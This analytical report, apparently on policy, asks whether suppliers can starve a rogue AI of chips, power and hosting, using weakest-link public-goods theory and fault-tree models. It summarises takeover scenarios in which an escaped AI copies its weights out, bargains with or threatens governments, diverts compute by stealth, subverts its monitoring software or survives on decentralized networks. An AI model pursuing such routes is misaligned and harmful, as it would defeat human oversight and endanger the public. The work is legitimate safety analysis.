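# Weakest-link problems in cutting off a rogue AI's supplies

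## The argument that one willing supplier is enough

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developer and its operator. It would still run on machines that people build, house and power, so one proposed defence is for everyone who could provide it with chips, electricity or data-centre space to refuse. A common objection is that this fails unless nearly all of them refuse, because the AI needs only one willing supplier. Economists would say that such a defence follows a weakest-link rule, under which a group gets only as much protection as its lowest contributor provides.

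In this report, an input is anything a rogue AI needs to keep running or to grow, and a supplier is a firm, state or person that can provide one. A withholding coalition is a group of suppliers that have agreed to refuse the AI an input, or whose governments have ordered them to. A defector is a supplier that knowingly gives the AI an input the coalition is withholding.

### What it takes to run an AI model

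A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte. A file that size fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model requires someone to load it into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. A large model does not fit on one chip, so several have to work together over fast connections.

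The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks in a building with a grid connection, a network connection and cooling. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Energy demand from AI* that cooling takes from about 7% of the electricity in the most efficient large data centres to over 30% in less efficient company data centres. Batteries and backup generators cover outages. The racks use an unusual amount of power for their size. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

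The supplies an AI needs depend on what it is doing. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but that "only a few" can run the same model afterwards. Sites like OpenAI's Stargate Abilene are at the top of the range. According to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Abilene will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

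Different parties supply what an AI needs to run. A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Utilities and power station crews provide the electricity, and telecoms companies provide the network. Technology companies own most of the large data centres and rent out part of the capacity, so a customer can use thousands of chips without owning any. Epoch AI lists Google's sites as running on Google's own chips and Amazon's on Amazon's, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI mainly use Nvidia's.

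Some of these inputs are flows (electricity, cooling and network traffic) and others are stocks (the installed chips, the building and the weights). The machines need power and cooling every second, and a data centre that loses its grid connection has only its batteries and whatever fuel it can get for its generators. Refusing a flow can therefore work within hours or days, but whoever refuses has to know where the AI is running and control the supply to that place. A manufacturer can refuse to supply new chips from another continent, without knowing where the AI is, but the AI keeps every chip it already has.

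### Why dependence looks reassuring

Jeffrey Heninger's essay for the research group AI Impacts responds to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a hostile AI kills everyone on Earth in the same second. Heninger argues that the AI would probably have killed itself too, because it needs people to run the power stations and make spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key organizations at each step and much of the knowledge held in engineers' heads. Heninger estimates that an AI with chips of evenly mixed ages and no replacements would lose between a seventh and a fifth of them every year.

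Heninger considers the obvious ways the AI might get around this problem. It could work out how to do everything itself, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, but Heninger replies that it would need all the relevant people, who are scattered across the world, and that this is much harder than winning over a small group of its choosing. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, since one that did not care about its own survival would have no reason to hold back.

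Forecasts differ on how long AI systems will depend on humans. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a population of AI systems that could keep making copies of itself if every human died, and thinks it more likely than not that one will exist within ten years. In a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave less than a 10% chance of this happening within twenty years, and a median estimate of fifty years. Lee's reasons are mostly practical, such as robots breaking down and the many odd jobs in mines and cable ducts that somebody has to do on site. Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, which Lee did not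 contest.

Heninger's essay is about an AI that kills its suppliers, and its argument applies less directly than it seems to suppliers who refuse to work. Engineers who are killed all stop work at once, but living engineers have to decide to stop, and some may not. Several readers raised this difference when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One wrote that an AI clever enough to see that it needed people would bargain with them. Another expected the easiest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping a number of humans around, possibly for generations.

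Even so, the AI's dependence on suppliers gives a coalition a real advantage, and this is the strongest basis for the reassuring view. The AI needs all its inputs together, so a coalition can cut it off by leaving it short of any one of them. Willing landlords, for example, can't make up for missing chips. On this view, the coalition needs solidarity only among the suppliers of one input, and it can choose the input with the fewest suppliers. Chip production is the natural candidate, since Barnett finds that there are few chip factories and few makers of the chips' memory or of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

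### Shulman's bargain with states

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman describes how an escaped AI might get around such a refusal. He supposes that the United States and its allies lead in AI and that one of their systems has copied its weights out. The AI approaches governments that are behind or shut out, such as North Korea, China and Russia, and offers them the technology to catch up in return for workers and physical infrastructure to build robots, or server farms under its own control. Shulman grants that neither side could easily trust the other, but the AI could begin by handing over things whose value the government can check at once. It would also point out that if this government declines, the leading powers will press on regardless, or somebody else will take the deal.

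A government that refuses the AI's offer is certain to lose the technology, but it gains safety only if every other potential supplier also refuses. The more strongly it expects a rival to accept, the less safety it can expect from refusing, and if it is convinced that a rival will accept, it sees no safety to gain. The AI therefore needs to persuade a government only that the others are unreliable, which may be easier than persuading it that the deal is safe if the governments already distrust one another.

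Patel doubted that any government would be "stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would not be. He found it easier to imagine the AI posing as a criminal gang that Amazon would not rent servers to. "One might hope that," Shulman answered, but he then listed the AI's advantages in dealing with a government. It could argue that it had never consented to human rule and bore nobody any ill will. It could combine its offer with threats against the country or its leader personally. It would know a great deal about the people it was negotiating with, and it might negotiate better than any human ever has. Shulman also pointed to the conquistadors, who overthrew the Aztec empire with an army made up overwhelmingly of local allies and later subjugated all of those allies.

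Shulman argues from plausibility and offers no case of a government accepting a comparable deal. Unlike the Aztecs' enemies, governments today can learn from what happened to the Aztecs. Shulman also concedes that large server farms are easy to identify and that the AI is most vulnerable in its earliest phase, and so would expect a takeover to start in secret if it could. An AI that approached governments around the world with an offer would give up that secrecy.

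### The "No-Off" problem

The same reasoning applies to computing networks that no one owns. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, considers models that thousands of strangers would train and run together over the internet. Each participant would contribute computing power and hold a fragment of the model in return for a share of what it earns. A few people can order an ordinary data centre's servers off, but a model on Long's network would keep running as long as enough participants stayed online to hold all of it. If it could influence people, it could keep recruiting new participants. Long writes that stopping it would require all participants to agree to withdraw their computers within a short time, and newcomers to refuse to join.

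Long envisions paid participants, and paid networks can grow much larger than volunteer ones. Folding@home, the largest volunteer network, drew over two million devices in March 2020 for coronavirus research, but it peaked at less than a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Bitcoin mining, which pays, used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, against roughly a quarter of a gigawatt for Meta's chips. The income that draws people into such a network is also what they would have to give up to shut it down, and the more capable the model, the more they would give up.

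Stopping the model would not require "all participants" to leave, because by Long's own description it stops once the computers still online are too few to hold it. How many could stay depends on the size of the model and on how many spare copies of each fragment the network keeps. Long also mentions that if the network checks only a sample of its members' work, outsiders could join without anyone's consent and wreck a training run with bad contributions, though at considerable expense. Such a network was still hypothetical at frontier scale when Long wrote, but Barnett reports that both leading AI companies and smaller groups have continued to publish methods for training across scattered machines. Long, who works on these networks, thinks that on balance they would make AI safer, but calls the lack of an off switch their most significant long-term risk.

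### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case against withholding runs as follows.

1. The AI needs inputs from outside. What bears on this is engineering: how long hardware lasts, and how much of the supply chain can run without people.
2. Many parties can supply each input. Counts of real suppliers test this, one input at a time.
3. Any one of them can supply enough. This takes a comparison between what the AI needs and what a single supplier has.
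4. At least one of them will. Economic theory, laboratory games and past refusals to supply all bear on this, as do tests and incidents with AI systems.
5. Nobody can stop that one. The evidence here is the record of enforcement, together with response plans and crisis exercises.

It follows that a withholding coalition fails unless it includes every possible supplier.

The conclusion follows only if the premises hold for every input. If an indispensable input has only a few owners and they all refuse, willing suppliers of other inputs do not help the AI. For each input, the willing supplier must also have enough of it and be impossible to stop. North Korea could offer Shulman's AI land and labour, but it would have to get advanced chips from abroad. A larger pool of potential suppliers is more likely to include a willing one, but most suppliers in a very large pool will be small, and the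 owner of one gaming computer cannot host a large model alone. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a small number of uncooperative states.

### Willing, unwitting and coerced supply

"At least one of them will" can be true without treachery, because an AI can get what it needs in other ways. A willing supplier knows what it is dealing with and agrees anyway, like the government in Shulman's scenario, but its motive need not be sinister. British officials once asked whether people could "just unplug" a dangerous AI. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay prompted by that question, observes that people whose livelihoods and comforts depend on a system have a reason to resist its removal, and asks who the "we" doing the unplugging would be.

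An unwitting supplier serves the AI without knowing who the customer is. In one scenario from *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, an AI obtains extra computing power inside its own laboratory through requests that look legitimate, and later pays for more with money it has earned online. Theft also counts, since the owner of a hijacked server hasn't agreed to supply anything. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, cites a Chinese AI agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency in secret. In the scenario that Shulman treats as central, everyone is an unwitting supplier. The AI has subverted the software meant to control it, and the reports look good, so people keep building data centres for it and don't know there is any reason to form a coalition to refuse it supplies.

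A coerced supplier knows it is supplying a rogue AI and would rather not, but fears the consequences of refusing. In Shulman's scenario, the AI threatens whole populations with engineered diseases and individual leaders with assassination. Cotra and Lee discuss coercion on a smaller scale. Cotra argues that a few "coerced people or willing defectors" would become a serious concern if automation cut the number of people needed to sustain AI systems from tens of millions to thousands or hundreds. Lee doubts that the number will fall so far, and hopes that people would not tolerate such orders.

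Suppliers who know they are serving a rogue AI count as defectors, even if they are coerced, but unwitting suppliers do not. Willing, coerced and unwitting suppliers need different remedies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes strict identity checks by cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms, as well as publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems. The checks are aimed at unwitting suppliers and the campaigns at willing ones, but neither does much for coerced suppliers, who need protection.

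### Three thresholds of need

How much counts as "enough" in the third premise depends on what the AI needs the input for. Its threshold of need is the amount it requires for a stated purpose, and the purposes that matter here are surviving, operating at scale and growing. These loosely follow the steps in Cotra's description of self-sufficiency, from avoiding a shutdown, to making more copies, to sustaining growth. A coalition that can't prevent the AI from achieving one of these purposes may still prevent it from achieving another.

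To survive, the AI needs at least one running copy, which by Barnett's account requires a few GPUs and the power to run them. A copy stored on a disk needs even less and can be started later. One defector or careless landlord could supply the necessary hardware and power.

To operate at scale, a rogue AI needs many copies working at once, on thousands of chips or more. That rules out most private owners as sole suppliers and leaves companies, states and large pools of small contributors. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis expect an AI confined to a few data centres to be fairly easy to shut off, if someone can find them, and one spread across personal computers to be much harder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) likewise reports that companies can turn off individual servers but have no single button for a system running on many. The number of chips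 needed can also fall, which could make an existing supplier sufficient. Cotra expects AI systems to fit more copies onto the same hardware for a while, by making their own code more efficient or distilling themselves into smaller models.

To grow, the AI needs new chips and new power every year, and for these it depends on the part of the supply chain with few suppliers. A defector with a warehouse full of GPUs can keep it running for years but can't make it new chips. A defector that could help it build its own factories and power stations would matter far more. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), economic sanctions, legal liability and even force may lose their effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy. By then the first premise would also be failing, and a coalition would have little left to withhold.

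## What public-goods theory says about refusals

The fourth premise of that argument, that at least one supplier will deal with the AI, is a claim about incentives. Economists study such incentives in the theory of public goods. A public good, such as clean air or national defence, is something that everyone in a group enjoys once it exists, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Nobody can shut out the people who did not pay, so each member has a reason to free ride, that is, to leave the cost to the rest. If many members do this, the group gets less of the good than they would willingly have paid for.

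Isolating a rogue AI would be a public good in this sense. A cloud company that turns the AI away loses a customer, while everyone gets the added safety, including rival companies that would have taken the money. So companies will probably refuse too rarely. The size of the shortfall depends on how the separate refusals combine, and the theory predicts a smaller shortfall in weakest-link cases than the term suggests.

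### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. Let xᵢ be the contribution of member i, and X the amount of the good the group gets.

- Summation rule: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link rule: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot rule: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the builders' total work, the summation rule applies. If the wall's height varies and attackers climb over the lowest point, the weakest-link rule applies. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the best-shot rule applies.

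Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link goods with a low-lying island called Anarchia, an example that Brooks retells to criticise in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each resident of Anarchia maintains the sea wall along their own stretch of coast, and no government makes them do it. If the sea rises above the lowest stretch of wall, it floods the whole island, so everyone's protection depends on the height of that stretch.

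### Two residents and a sea wall

Suppose Anarchia has two residents, Ana and Ben, and each metre of height costs its builder 4. If the lower of their two walls is X metres high, the protection is worth 12X − X² to Ana and 8X − X² to Ben, who has less to lose. The table shows what each has left after paying for his or her own wall, if both build to the same height.

| Height of both walls | Ana | Ben | Together |
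|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 m | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 m | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 m | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Ana would like both walls to be four metres high, and Ben would like two. To find out where they end up, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose both walls are one metre high. If Ana adds a second metre, she pays 4 more but gains no protection, because the sea still comes in over Ben's wall. If she goes without a wall, she saves 4 but loses protection worth 11. The same is true for Ben, with smaller numbers, so two one-metre walls are a Nash equilibrium.

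The same reasoning shows that every common height from zero to two metres is stable. Zero is stable because a wall on one coast is useless if the other coast is open. Three metres is not stable, since Ben can drop to two, saving 4 and losing protection worth only 3. Cornes and Hartley (2006) prove in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* that, for any number of players and under standard assumptions about their preferences, the equilibria are exactly the common levels up to the lowest of the players' preferred levels.

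Two metres is the best stable height for both residents, but their combined total is highest at three metres. Ben, the less willing of the two, sets the level. If he valued protection as much as Ana does, both would want four metres, which would be stable, and no other common height would be better for the pair. Varian shows that with identical players the best equilibrium is efficient however large the group. But when players' costs differ, a larger group does worse, because each new member may be less willing than anyone already there. Under the summation rule, a larger group does better because it is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply.

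The residents' expectations of each other determine which of the stable heights they reach. Hirshleifer thought it reasonable to expect the best one, and Varian gives a reason. If Ana builds first and Ben can see her wall, she can safely build two metres, because Ben will then want to match it. She gains nothing by building higher, since Ben won't build above two metres. Two metres is therefore the only equilibrium when they build in turn.

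### Refusal as a minimum

To apply this to a rogue AI, let xᵢ be the degree to which supplier i refuses it some input, from 0 (the supplier provides everything the AI needs) to 1 (the supplier provides nothing). Suppose that any one supplier could meet the AI's whole need, and that the AI buys from whichever offers it most. The AI then gets the largest of the amounts 1 − xᵢ. The supplier that offers the most is also the one that refuses the least, so

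min(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 − max(1 − x₁, …, 1 − xₙ).

The left-hand side is how isolated the AI is. If three suppliers refuse to the degrees 1, 0.9 and 0.4, isolation is 0.4 and the AI gets 0.6 of what it needs, all from the third supplier. A weakest-link good for the coalition is therefore a best-shot good for the AI. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) gives measures against money laundering as a real case of the weakest-link rule. These measures fail as long as some countries offer tax havens and supervise their banks loosely, because the launderer can choose the country.

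The formula overstates the coalition's success if the AI can combine supplies. Such an AI would take 0.1 from the second supplier as well as 0.6 from the third, for a total of 0.7. This error disappears when every supplier either refuses completely or provides everything the AI needs, because one seller is then enough. The weakest-link rule is therefore exact for all-or-nothing refusals by large suppliers but only approximate for partial refusals. It does not apply when no single supplier can meet the AI's need.

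The identity covers quantities but not motives. Cornes and Hartley find that under the best-shot rule, every equilibrium has a single contributor and everyone else free-rides. If the AI relied on unpaid sympathisers, each might leave the risk to another, which would help the coalition. But a supplier that sells to the AI keeps the payment, so it has no reason to wait for another to sell.

### What the rule does to free riding

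Hirshleifer's main finding is that, compared with the summation rule, the weakest-link rule reduces free riding and the best-shot rule increases it. Harrison and Hirshleifer repeat this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and report that their experiments support it. People usually cite the weakest-link rule as a reason to expect failure, but its effect on free riding favors success.

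The reason is that each contribution is decisive. Suppose two residents who value protection as Ana does instead pile earth onto one shared wall, so that their efforts add up. Each is content once the wall reaches four metres, whoever built it. One can therefore build all four metres while the other builds nothing, although five would be best for the pair. With separate walls, neither can leave the work to the other, because a resident who builds nothing gets no protection. Hirshleifer used the same idea to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

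In a simple textbook game by Jack and David Hirshleifer, which Brooks reproduces, each of two players chooses whether to contribute at a cost of 1. Each receives 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. In our case, contributing means refusing to supply the AI, the cost of 1 is the lost sale, and the 2 is what the AI's isolation is worth to each supplier. If one supplier refuses, the other is left with 1 if it refuses too and 0 if it sells, so it refuses. It has no incentive to free-ride on the first supplier's refusal, because its own sale would undo the AI's isolation.

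The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on at least one supplier having more to gain than to lose by selling to the AI, which the weakest-link rule does not establish. Let g be what a supplier gains by selling, and h the harm it would itself suffer if the AI got its supplies. When all the others refuse, a supplier sells only if g is greater than h. If g is smaller than h for every supplier, universal refusal is stable, however many suppliers there are.

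That premise may well be true. Only the supplier's own share of the harm counts toward h, so a supplier can still gain on balance from a sale whose total harm is a thousand times what it earns. A supplier that thinks the danger is exaggerated will put h close to zero, and so will one that expects to be ruined whether or not it sells. Threats raise g, because avoiding punishment counts as a gain from selling. But if a supplier expects the AI to kill or subjugate everyone, itself included, h is enormous, and no ordinary price would make the sale worthwhile. So the number of suppliers whose g exceeds h depends a good deal on what they believe about the AI. The calculation leaves out unwitting suppliers, who don't know there is any harm to weigh.

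Distrust can also break a coalition in which every member would prefer to refuse. The textbook game has another stable outcome in which both players sell, because a refusal does no good if the other supplier is selling anyway. If p is the chance that all the others refuse, refusing is worthwhile only when p is greater than g/h, which is one half in the textbook game. Shulman points out that the AI need only persuade a government that the others are unreliable, and g/h is how low the AI must push that government's estimate of p. If a supplier would lose a hundred times what it would gain, it should refuse as long as it sees more than a 1% chance that all the others will refuse.

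Suppliers would also know little about each other's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, Barbieri and Malueg study players who start out alike but then each privately learn what contributing will cost them. Even the best equilibrium is then inefficient, so the efficient result for identical players depends on their knowing that they are identical.

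The comparison with Anarchia also leaves out that a rogue AI, unlike the sea, would bargain. Varian sketches a contest between one defender and one attacker, in which the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less of a burden to the defender than to the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. In the opposite case, the attacker keeps pressing and the defender has to do everything it can. An AI facing shutdown might have its whole future at stake, so it would be rash to count on it giving up. It could also concentrate its offers on the supplier most likely to accept, whereas the coalition needs every supplier to refuse.

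### When a low contribution hurts but does not ruin

Hirshleifer's correction to one of his diagrams, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), described the strict minimum as an extreme case. Later economists study a milder version, called a weaker-link good, in which effort beyond the lowest contributor's still brings some benefit, but less and less as it rises above that minimum. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett, 2006) treats the prevention of invasive species this way. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives the enforcement of treaties as another example, including efforts to stop the smuggling of endangered species or of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country with slack customs officers lets some contraband through, but checks at other borders still catch some.

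Many refusals would probably look like this. If the defector can provide only part of what the AI wants, every other refusal still reduces the AI's supplies, so the rest of the coalition has a reason to keep refusing.

The drawback is that free riding returns. Arce and Sandler analyze two weaker-link games in which two players can each give nothing, one unit or two, and each unit lowers the giver's payoff by 2. In both games, each player receives a benefit of 8 if both give two units. In one of the games, each player receives a benefit of only 2 if one player gives one unit and the other gives nothing. It is then stable for both players to give two units, but six other outcomes are also stable, including some in which one player gives less than the other or nothing.

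In the other game that lone unit is worth 3, and the later units mostly add less. Full contribution is no longer stable, because a player who drops from two units to one saves 2 and loses only 1.5. The only stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices) have one player giving one unit and the other giving nothing, which leaves them with 1 and 3 after costs, when they could have had 4 each. The more a partial effort achieves, the easier it is for each player to leave the rest to the other.

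A result from Cornes and Hartley is harder on the hopeful reading. They use a formula that covers the whole range of cases:

X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ = 1, the formula gives the sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum, and as ρ rises towards plus infinity, it approaches the maximum. Weaker-link goods, where ρ is below 1, have only one equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley show by example that this equilibrium need not approach the best of the weakest-link equilibria as the rule approaches the minimum. In a simple version of their example, identical players would each like everyone to contribute half their income, and that outcome is stable under the exact minimum rule. Under a rule that departs only slightly from the minimum, each of the n players contributes 1/(n + 1) of their income, which is a third in a group of two and an eleventh in a group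 of ten.

This happens because the exact minimum has a sharp corner. When all contributions are equal, anyone who cuts theirs by one unit lowers the total by a full unit. If the corner is even slightly rounded, the same cut lowers the total by only about 1/n of a unit, which is too little to deter the cut. Hirshleifer's encouraging result depends on each member's refusal being completely decisive. This is roughly true of a few large suppliers, any of which could meet the AI's whole need, but less so as suppliers get smaller and more numerous.

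### What an agreement can add

So far each supplier has acted alone. Caparrós and Finus ask when an agreement improves on that. In their model, each player first decides whether to join. The members then choose the contribution levels that are best for them jointly, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Members can leave whenever they like, which seems right for states, since no world authority can hold them to a promise.

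If all the players are alike, and we assume they settle on the best of the available equilibria, an agreement adds nothing. Each player already wants the level of provision that is best for the group, so every possible coalition produces the same outcome. Without that assumption, even identical suppliers might need an agreement to assure one another that they will all refuse.

If the players differ and cannot pay each other, they need an agreement to raise the group above the level it reaches voluntarily, but such an agreement cannot hold. It has to include the least willing player, who sets the group's level. That player already has the level it likes best, so any increase makes it worse off and it leaves. On Anarchia, Ben would refuse to sign a treaty for three-metre walls. A treaty among suppliers who were going to refuse anyway would be stable, but it would not isolate the AI any further.

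Payments between members change this. Ben loses 1 and Ana gains 3 when they go from two metres to three, so if she pays him 2, both are better off by 1. Caparrós and Finus show that when players differ and can pay each other, there is always at least one stable agreement that raises the level and leaves everyone better off than with no agreement. Each member receives at least what it could get by leaving. This is possible only if the members who want a higher level gain more from the agreement than the reluctant ones lose.

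An agreement is most likely to hold when the reluctant members all want nearly as much as the agreement requires and one member wants far more. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016), the working paper behind the article, has an example with four players whose preferred levels are 8, 8.33, 8.33 and 9.09. An agreement among all four sets the level at 8.57. By staying in rather than leaving, the three reluctant members lose about 1.2 between them and the keen one gains about 2.5, so it can compensate them and still be better off. Without the keen member, an agreement among the other three does not hold.

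Although a supplier can't free ride on other suppliers' refusals, a government can free ride on other governments' payments to a holdout. A group of governments making these payments is therefore better with one very keen member than with several moderately keen ones, because each of the several could leave and count on the others to keep paying.

An agreement is least stable when one player is far less willing to contribute than the rest. That is also when an agreement would help most, because without one the group would contribute very little. Caparrós and Finus call this a paradox in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, an earlier draft. They find that the differences between players that make agreements stable go with small gains from cooperation. In the four-player example, the agreement raises the group's total payoff by less than half a percent.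 Unfortunately, the typical fear about a rogue AI is that one holdout will want to sell to it when nearly everyone else wants to refuse.

Where a government has power over the suppliers, it can use penalties instead. Varian finds that under the weakest-link rule, making people pay for the damage whenever the system fails is generally not enough. A negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of care, and only those who fall short of it are liable. With a standard of three metres, Ben would save a net 1 by building only two, but he would owe Ana 7 for her lost protection, so three metres becomes stable. Everyone can also use the legal standard to predict which of the many possible levels the others will choose. For a rogue AI, the penalty would have to apply to the sale itself, because the suppliers might not survive the harm.

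### A wall around one's own land

Brooks, an economist at the University of Tasmania, objects that Anarchia is not a weakest-link case, because a resident can build a wall around their whole property, including the side facing the neighbour. If a square island is divided into two equal strips, each resident's coastline is as long as two sides of the square, and the boundary between them is as long as one side. Ana can therefore protect herself completely, whatever Ben does, for one and a half times the cost of walling only her coast.

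With the numbers above, a metre of height would then cost her 6 instead of 4. She would build three metres and come out 9 ahead, even if Ben built nothing. That is less than the 12 she gets when Ben builds two metres, so she still prefers his cooperation. But his wall is now worth only 3 to her instead of 12, which limits what she would pay for it. Brooks also points out that Ben could use Ana's inner wall, and that two residents acting separately would build five sides of wall where four would do. An agreement would therefore save money as well as solve the problem of trust.

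Whether this objection applies to refusals depends on whether a supplier can protect itself from an AI that somebody else is supplying. It can do so at least partly against some harms. For example, a country can secure its own networks against an AI running abroad, much as Ana can wall off her boundary with Ben. It could do much less about an engineered disease, and nothing about an AI that had taken over the world. The objection therefore fails for the worst harms, and isolation remains a shared good. It is sound for lesser harms, where the countries best able to protect themselves have the least reason to pay a holdout to refuse, although they may also be the most able to afford it.

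Brooks makes similar objections to other stock examples. Wartime convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, although economists often say that a convoy moves at the speed of its slowest ship. The Queen Mary crossed most of the Atlantic alone, relying on her speed. A coalition cannot protect itself by expelling a defector, because the defector goes on selling to the AI.

Another stock example of a weakest-link problem is a military front, but Brooks replies that in the First World War an enemy could overrun parts of a front without the whole front collapsing. Brooks's account is a better model for a coalition that hopes to survive a defection, because a breach does not defeat the coalition if too little gets through.

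## Counting the defectors a coalition can survive

Arithmetic partly determines how much has to get through a breach before a coalition fails. This section illustrates the arithmetic with a model made for this report, using invented firms and round numbers. In the model, as in reality, a rogue AI needs all its inputs at once, which helps the coalition, but it can usually turn to several suppliers for each input, which makes the coalition's job harder.

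### A model with several inputs

Suppose we measure the AI's activity in units of 1,000 running chips. Each unit needs the chips, enough hall space to house them and 2 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. To find how many units each input could support if everything else were plentiful, we add what the AI already holds to what defectors offer it, then divide by what one unit needs. The smallest of these numbers is the most units the AI can run.

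In symbols, let Sⱼ be the AI's own stock of input j, Dⱼ the total that defectors offer, and nⱼ the need per unit. The level of operation is

L = the minimum, over all inputs j, of (Sⱼ + Dⱼ) / nⱼ

For example, an AI might hold 5,000 chips and get 20,000 more from defectors, who also offer it hall space for 30,000 chips and 16 megawatts of power. The chips would support 25 units and the space 30, but the power supports only 8. So 8,000 chips run and 17,000 sit idle. Another defector with chips would be no use to this AI, while one with 2 spare megawatts would add a whole unit. (For electricity, the AI's stock means generators it controls. Batteries count only until they run down.)

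A complete cut is a refusal that leaves the AI below its threshold of need for at least one input. If the AI's purpose takes L* units, a refusal is a complete cut when Sⱼ + Dⱼ is less than L* × nⱼ for some input j. One such input is enough, because the minimum can't exceed any of the numbers it is taken from.

Within a single input, the AI has the advantage because it can combine offers from whoever is willing. The number of suppliers that must refuse depends on the gap between what the AI needs and what it already holds. Every supplier's refusal is necessary only if even the smallest could fill the gap alone, but a single defector can be enough to defeat the cutoff whenever the largest could fill it. The objection that one willing supplier is enough tends to treat these two conditions as the same. Many real cases may lie between them, where some suppliers could defeat the cutoff by defecting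 alone and others could not.

### Cut sets and path sets

Reliability engineers have a well-developed theory of such arrangements. Parts are in series if the machine needs all of them, and in parallel if one can stand in for another. In the model, the inputs are in series and the suppliers of each input are in parallel. *Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) gives the standard formula for a series system, which performs only as well as its worst-performing part, and describes larger systems that nest series and parallel arrangements.

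The model departs from the textbook only in using the summation rule within each input, because chips from two defectors add up. In *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (2021), a parallel system performs as well as its best part, which is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule. That rule suits a backup pump that takes over when the main one breaks.

The standard tool for finding weak points is the minimal cut set. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines a cut set as a combination of basic events, such as component failures, that can cause the failure under study. A cut set is minimal if all of its events must occur for it to cause that failure. Here the system is the AI's supply network and each basic event is a supplier's refusal, so a minimal cut set is a group of suppliers who can stop the AI if they all refuse, but not if any one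 of them keeps supplying it. NASA describes cut sets with a single member as often being "weak links". In this case, a weak link is a weakness for the AI because it is a supplier the AI cannot replace.

The counterpart of a minimal cut set is a minimal path set, which here is a group of defectors just big enough to keep the AI running. *Constructive covers of a finite set* notes that every minimal cut set shares at least one member with every minimal path set. A coalition therefore succeeds only if it includes someone from every group that could keep the AI running. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) describes how to derive the minimal cut sets from the minimal path sets, and the reverse. A planner who knew which groups of suppliers could sustain an AI could therefore work out which refusals would stop it.

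### Twenty hosting firms

In a hypothetical market, 20 firms rent out computing. Four have 200,000 chips each, six have 20,000 each and ten have 1,000 each, for a total of 930,000. The AI has no hardware of its own, power is plentiful, and each firm's data centers have room only for the chips it owns. The table shows the smallest group of firms whose refusal would cut off the AI, for three levels of computing it might need.

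| Chips the AI needs | Smallest refusal that works | Chips the other firms can offer | Chips on offer if one refuser gives in | Fewest defectors who can meet the need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All 20 firms | 0 | At least 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | The 10 larger firms and 1 small one | 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 | At least 10,000 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 3 of the 4 largest firms | 200,000 + (6 × 20,000) + (10 × 1,000) = 330,000 | 530,000 | 3 |

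At 100 chips the objection is entirely right. Any of the 20 firms could host the AI, so all of them must refuse.

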